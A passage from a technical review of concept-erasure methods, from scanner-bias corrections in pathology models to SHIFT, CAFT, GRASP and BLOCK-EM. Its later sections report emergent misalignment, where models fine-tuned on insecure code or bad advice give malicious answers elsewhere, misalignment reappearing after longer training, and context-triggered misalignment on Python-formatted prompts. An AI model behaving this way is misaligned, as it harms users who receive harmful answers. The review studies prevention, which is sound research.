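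Better results have been reported for methods that learn a correction, though often on different measures. In *fmMAP*, Nguyen and Ho (2026) transformed the embeddings of eight pathology models, which made the site harder to predict and improved tissue-type classification. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that a trained projection made predictions more consistent between scanners and better at identifying EGFR status, a genetic marker in cancer. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) describes adversarial training that removed hospital-specific features while preserving accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the robustness index rose for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. That index compares how strongly biology and hospital affect which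 embeddings are nearest neighbours, so a higher value doesn't by itself show better accuracy at a new hospital.

The clearest gain from a simple projection is on images of white blood cells. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on three others from different scanners. Projecting out the three main directions in which the datasets differed raised the average F1 score on the other scanners by 0.063, without lowering it on the original one. The gain was 0.145 for the small version of DINOv2 but close to zero for BiomedCLIP. Three directions can capture all the differences between the averages of four datasets, so the edit probably used unlabelled images from the test scanners. If so, the result applies only when images from the new scanner are already available.

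Sharma and Tapadiva also ran into the problem that TC-LEACE addresses, which is that an overall average mixes the unwanted concept with the task. They rescaled each new scanner's embeddings using that scanner's mean and spread. This helped when all five cell types were equally common, but it lowered F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 with realistic mixtures dominated by neutrophils, because the average then reflected the mixture of cells as well as the scanner. When they instead used the classifier's predictions to compute an average for each cell type and gave the types equal weight, F1 rose in all 18 combinations of scanner and cell mixture, by 0.059 on average. With the true cell types, which one wouldn't know in practice, the gain was 0.098.

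## Removing concepts while a model is being trained

Erasure can't add features that a trained network never learned, such as those of the cars and trucks that appear alongside digits in Kirichenko and colleagues' images. But if the digits had been hidden during training, the network would have had to learn to recognise the vehicles to lower its loss.

A projection inside the network can hide a concept in this way. Suppose we project an unwanted direction v, with length 1, out of a layer's output h before passing it on. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected vector, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to h as

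g − (v·g)v

This has no component along v. The earlier layers therefore get no signal through h to change what they compute along v, and the later layers never receive that component. Learning has to use other directions. The weakness is that those directions may come to carry the same concept.

### Adversarial probes at several layers

Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, suppress a concept throughout the training of an image classifier. Ordinary adversarial removal needs concept labels for the training data. Their method instead learns the concept from a separate concept dataset, such as pictures with and without stripes. It repeats these steps during training:

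1. At each of several chosen layers, fit a linear probe v to predict the concept in the concept dataset, with a penalty on its squared length.
2. Add the squared lengths of the fitted probes to the classifier's loss.
3. Update the network to lower this total, allowing for the way each fitted probe changes with the network.

The added term, which Klochkov and colleagues call a heuristic, is closely related to linear guardedness. If half of the concept dataset shows the concept, the best v is zero exactly when the two halves have the same average at that layer. The term therefore reaches zero only when the layer linearly guards the concept on that dataset. Using a separate concept dataset can also keep the probe from learning the task instead of the concept, as long as the task and the concept are unrelated in that dataset.

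Klochkov and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits with a striped background whose angle indicated the digit. The test digits had no stripes. With a probe at the last hidden layer only, two networks were 97% to 98% accurate. A third, whose last convolutional layer cut the output from about 14,000 numbers to 3,000, reached only 84%. Adding a probe at a wide middle layer raised its accuracy to about 98%. They suggest that a sharp narrowing mixes the concept with other features, so that removing it later also removes useful information.

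The choice of layers mattered even more in a 14-layer residual network. Placing probes at all six layers that precede a narrowing gave over 90% accuracy on both striped and plain digits. Some other choices gave 100% on striped digits but only 20% to 47% on plain ones (assuming the paper's column headings are swapped, as they appear to be). Using letters instead of digits as the concept dataset lowered accuracy by only about three points in one of the other networks, even though that network was never trained on plain digits.

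Results on standard tests were mixed. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the coloured-digits dataset, colour matches the label 90% of the time, and a quarter of the labels are wrong.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Striped digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 0.2 | 93.0 |
| JTT | 81.1 | 86.0 | 71.5 | 91.1 |
| Deep Concept Removal | 83.9 | 68.2 | 57.4 | 96.5 |
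| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 72.7 | 96.0 |

On Waterbirds, removing the background during training lowered accuracy by 17 points. Klochkov and colleagues think that low-level features such as colour and background are too deeply ingrained in the network to remove easily. Removing a concept during training evidently does not guarantee success. JSE and balanced refitting both did well on Waterbirds when applied to networks that were already trained, though in different set-ups.

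In a harder test, the researchers removed every blond man from the CelebA training data, so group DRO had no examples of them to reweight. With concept removal, a ResNet-18 classified the hair of 81.1% of blond men correctly, compared with 73.3% after ordinary training. For the larger ResNet-50, the figures were 80.3% and 76.8%. These gains are uncertain because the standard deviations across runs were 4.0 to 8.5 points and the validation data used to choose settings included blond men.

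### Sparse autoencoders as a source of directions

To fit a probe, someone has to name the concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of candidate directions, and a person can decide which ones are unwanted. It approximates an internal vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, called a feature, and fᵢ measures how active that feature is for the current input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sizes of the fᵢ. The penalty makes most of the fᵢ zero for any one input. There are usually far more features than coordinates, so the features can't all be at right angles to each other.

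Setting a feature's activity to zero is therefore different from projecting out its direction. Take v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = 2v₁ + v₂ = (2.6, 0.8), where the first feature's activity f₁ is the coefficient on v₁. Setting f₁ to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is all of v₂. Projecting out v₁ leaves (0, 0.8), because it also removes the part of v₂ that lies along v₁.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), which sets features to zero. They trained a classifier on the occupational biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Balanced refitting is impossible with such data because it includes no female professors or male nurses. LEACE would fail too, because making the average representations of the two genders equal would remove all linear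 information about profession.

The classifier was linear and used averaged embeddings from Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature inside the language model were zero, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. For each one, read the texts that activate it most and list the words whose probability it changes. One feature responded to female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née", while another responded to "nurse" and "RN".
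3. Set to zero the features that a person judges irrelevant to the task. The researchers chose 55 of the 67.
4. If desired, refit the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

The test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, where 50% is chance.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
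|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The refitted classifier matched the average accuracy of one trained on balanced data and came within three points of it in the worst group. The training labels couldn't be used to distinguish gender from profession, so the method relied on human judgement. Choosing features this way also gave better worst-group accuracy than choosing the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender on balanced data. The 2024 version of the paper doesn't compare these results with those from removing 55 random features.

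But the biographies may be too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a simpler method that deletes gender-related words and trains a classifier on another model's word embeddings. Trained on the biased biographies, this classifier was 92.7% accurate on unbiased ones, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data. Good results on this task therefore don't require a sparse autoencoder. SHIFT could still be useful when nobody knows what the misleading cue is, because its list of influential features might reveal it. To delete the right words, someone has to suspect gender beforehand.

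This method requires a trained autoencoder for each part of the model and a person to read every influential feature. The autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the internal vectors, and a concept encoded in that part would have no feature for the person to read.

### Blocking directions during fine-tuning

SHIFT leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar choice while the language model itself is learning:

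1. Find candidate directions in the model's internal vectors, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most.
2. Interpret the candidates and select the unwanted ones.
3. Fine-tune the model, projecting out the selected directions on every forward pass.

One test of CAFT concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When they presented the same code as educational, the model did not give such answers. The model thus seems to have learned from the original training data both to write insecure code and to behave like a malicious person, and the malicious behavior carried over to other topics.

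In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They judged 100 answers to each of eight general questions. The task score is the share of 1,000 new coding prompts that led to insecure code, so a high score means the model learned the behavior in the fine-tuning data. The score was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

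| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not reported | 87.3% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With principal components, CAFT prevented seven eighths of the misalignment but lost about a sixth of the task-score gain from fine-tuning. With autoencoder features, it kept slightly more of that gain but prevented less than half of the misalignment. So the source of the directions made a large difference, even though people chose the unwanted ones in both cases.

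GRASP's lead over CAFT is less clear than it looks in the table. The difference between 0.5% and 0.0% is about four answers in 800. GRASP also reached its best task score after three epochs (full passes through the data), while ordinary fine-tuning lasted about two. After two epochs, GRASP scored between the two CAFT versions.

### Finding the spurious direction without labels

GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) looks for the unwanted direction in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that each training example's gradient is the sum of a spurious part, αᵢuvᵀ, and a task part. The matrix uvᵀ responds to the direction v in its input and produces the direction u in its output. Under their assumptions, u and v are the same for every example, and only the strength αᵢ varies. The task part is assumed to be spread over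 many directions because, for example, writing insecure code involves many kinds of vulnerability.

Adding up the gradients makes the spurious part accumulate in one direction. Let α be its average strength, m the overall size of the average task gradient, and r the number of directions over which the task is evenly spread. If u₁ and v₁ are the top singular vectors of the total weight change, then

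|u₁·u| · |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2m/(α√r) − sampling error

The left side is 1 when the recovered directions are exactly right. It is at least 0.8, apart from sampling error, when m is half of α and r is 25. When r is 1, the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative.

The proof also assumes that α is much larger than m. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this holds for spurious links because they are unlikely under the pretrained model, which would not predict malicious intent behind every piece of code. But the algorithm doesn't check this assumption. If the task dominates the weight change, the top singular vectors describe the task, and GRASP will block the task instead of the spurious link. The researchers suggest inspecting the vectors and using domain knowledge, which requires human judgement. The proof also treats the weight change as a simple sum of gradients, whereas in real fine-tuning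 the gradients change as the model learns.

The method needs two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record the change in each adapted weight matrix.
2. Compute the top singular vectors u and v of each change.
3. Start again from the original model, and at every step replace each matrix's gradient G by G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

This prevents training from creating a new link from v to u but preserves any link the original model had. CAFT instead removes the whole direction from the internal vectors, even where the model uses it for something legitimate.

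In a second experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested the effect of timing directly. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice, and projected out directions found by their unsupervised method either during fine-tuning or only afterwards. The task score, from 0 to 5, measures how closely answers to new medical questions followed the style of the training data.

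| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Directions removed afterwards | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| Directions removed during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

Removing the directions from the finished model nearly halved the task score, and the model properly answered only 33% of the medical questions. Removing them during fine-tuning preserved the task score, as expected from the argument about timing, but left more misalignment. The misalignment figures are based on few answers, about ten for 1.3% and about two for 0.3%.

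In the third experiment, the same small model was fine-tuned on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. Its answers on other political topics moved from 0.336 to 0.473 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). With GRASP, the score rose only to 0.397. Removing directions after fine-tuning gave 0.416 and removing them during fine-tuning gave 0.459, so here removing them afterwards reduced the drift more.

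The model fine-tuned with GRASP also gave more substantive financial advice than the one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, scoring 0.99 compared with 0.77. But the original model had scored 1.69, so fine-tuning had made the advice less substantive, and anything that made the model change less might have helped. On average, the blocked direction accounted for 63% of the variance in the weight change.

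### Random directions and detours

Neither Gilligan-Lee and colleagues nor Klochkov and colleagues tested random directions. A random direction would be a weak control for GRASP, because in a matrix with a million entries it would hardly overlap with the gradient. A more informative control would be to block the second-largest direction, or to stop training once the weights had changed by the same amount as with GRASP.

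Early stopping is a serious alternative because it requires no choice of concept. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task. After medical fine-tuning, stopping early kept untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases. Still, GRASP scored 92.3% on the task after three epochs on insecure code, which would be hard to reach with too little training.

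Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did include a random control. They experimentally selected 20 autoencoder features that increased misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when reversed in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they applied a penalty when these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. The features remain available to the model because the method does not project them out.

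In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on data full of bad financial advice, the strongest penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. A more moderate penalty on the same features reduced misalignment by 93% on average over six kinds of training data, while increasing incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and reducing task performance by 4% in relative terms. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most helped only partly, so the reduction depended on which features were penalised.

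Longer training brought the misalignment back, to about 32% after two epochs in one run. It disappeared when Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the internal states at the penalised layer with those of the original model. The model had apparently come to use other directions, in or before that layer, for the same purpose. Misalignment also rose in a variant of GRASP that used a labelled direction, from 0.6% of coherent answers after one epoch to 3.3% after two.

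Removing a badly chosen direction can also do harm. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model reduced its misalignment, but removing one found in a version trained on insecure code increased it.

Low scores on a few general questions may also miss misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), diluting insecure code to 5% of the training data reduced or eliminated misalignment on the usual questions, but misalignment reappeared when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the training data. Those experiments tested remedies other than GRASP, such as further training on harmless data, so it is unclear whether GRASP's score of zero would hold on such prompts.
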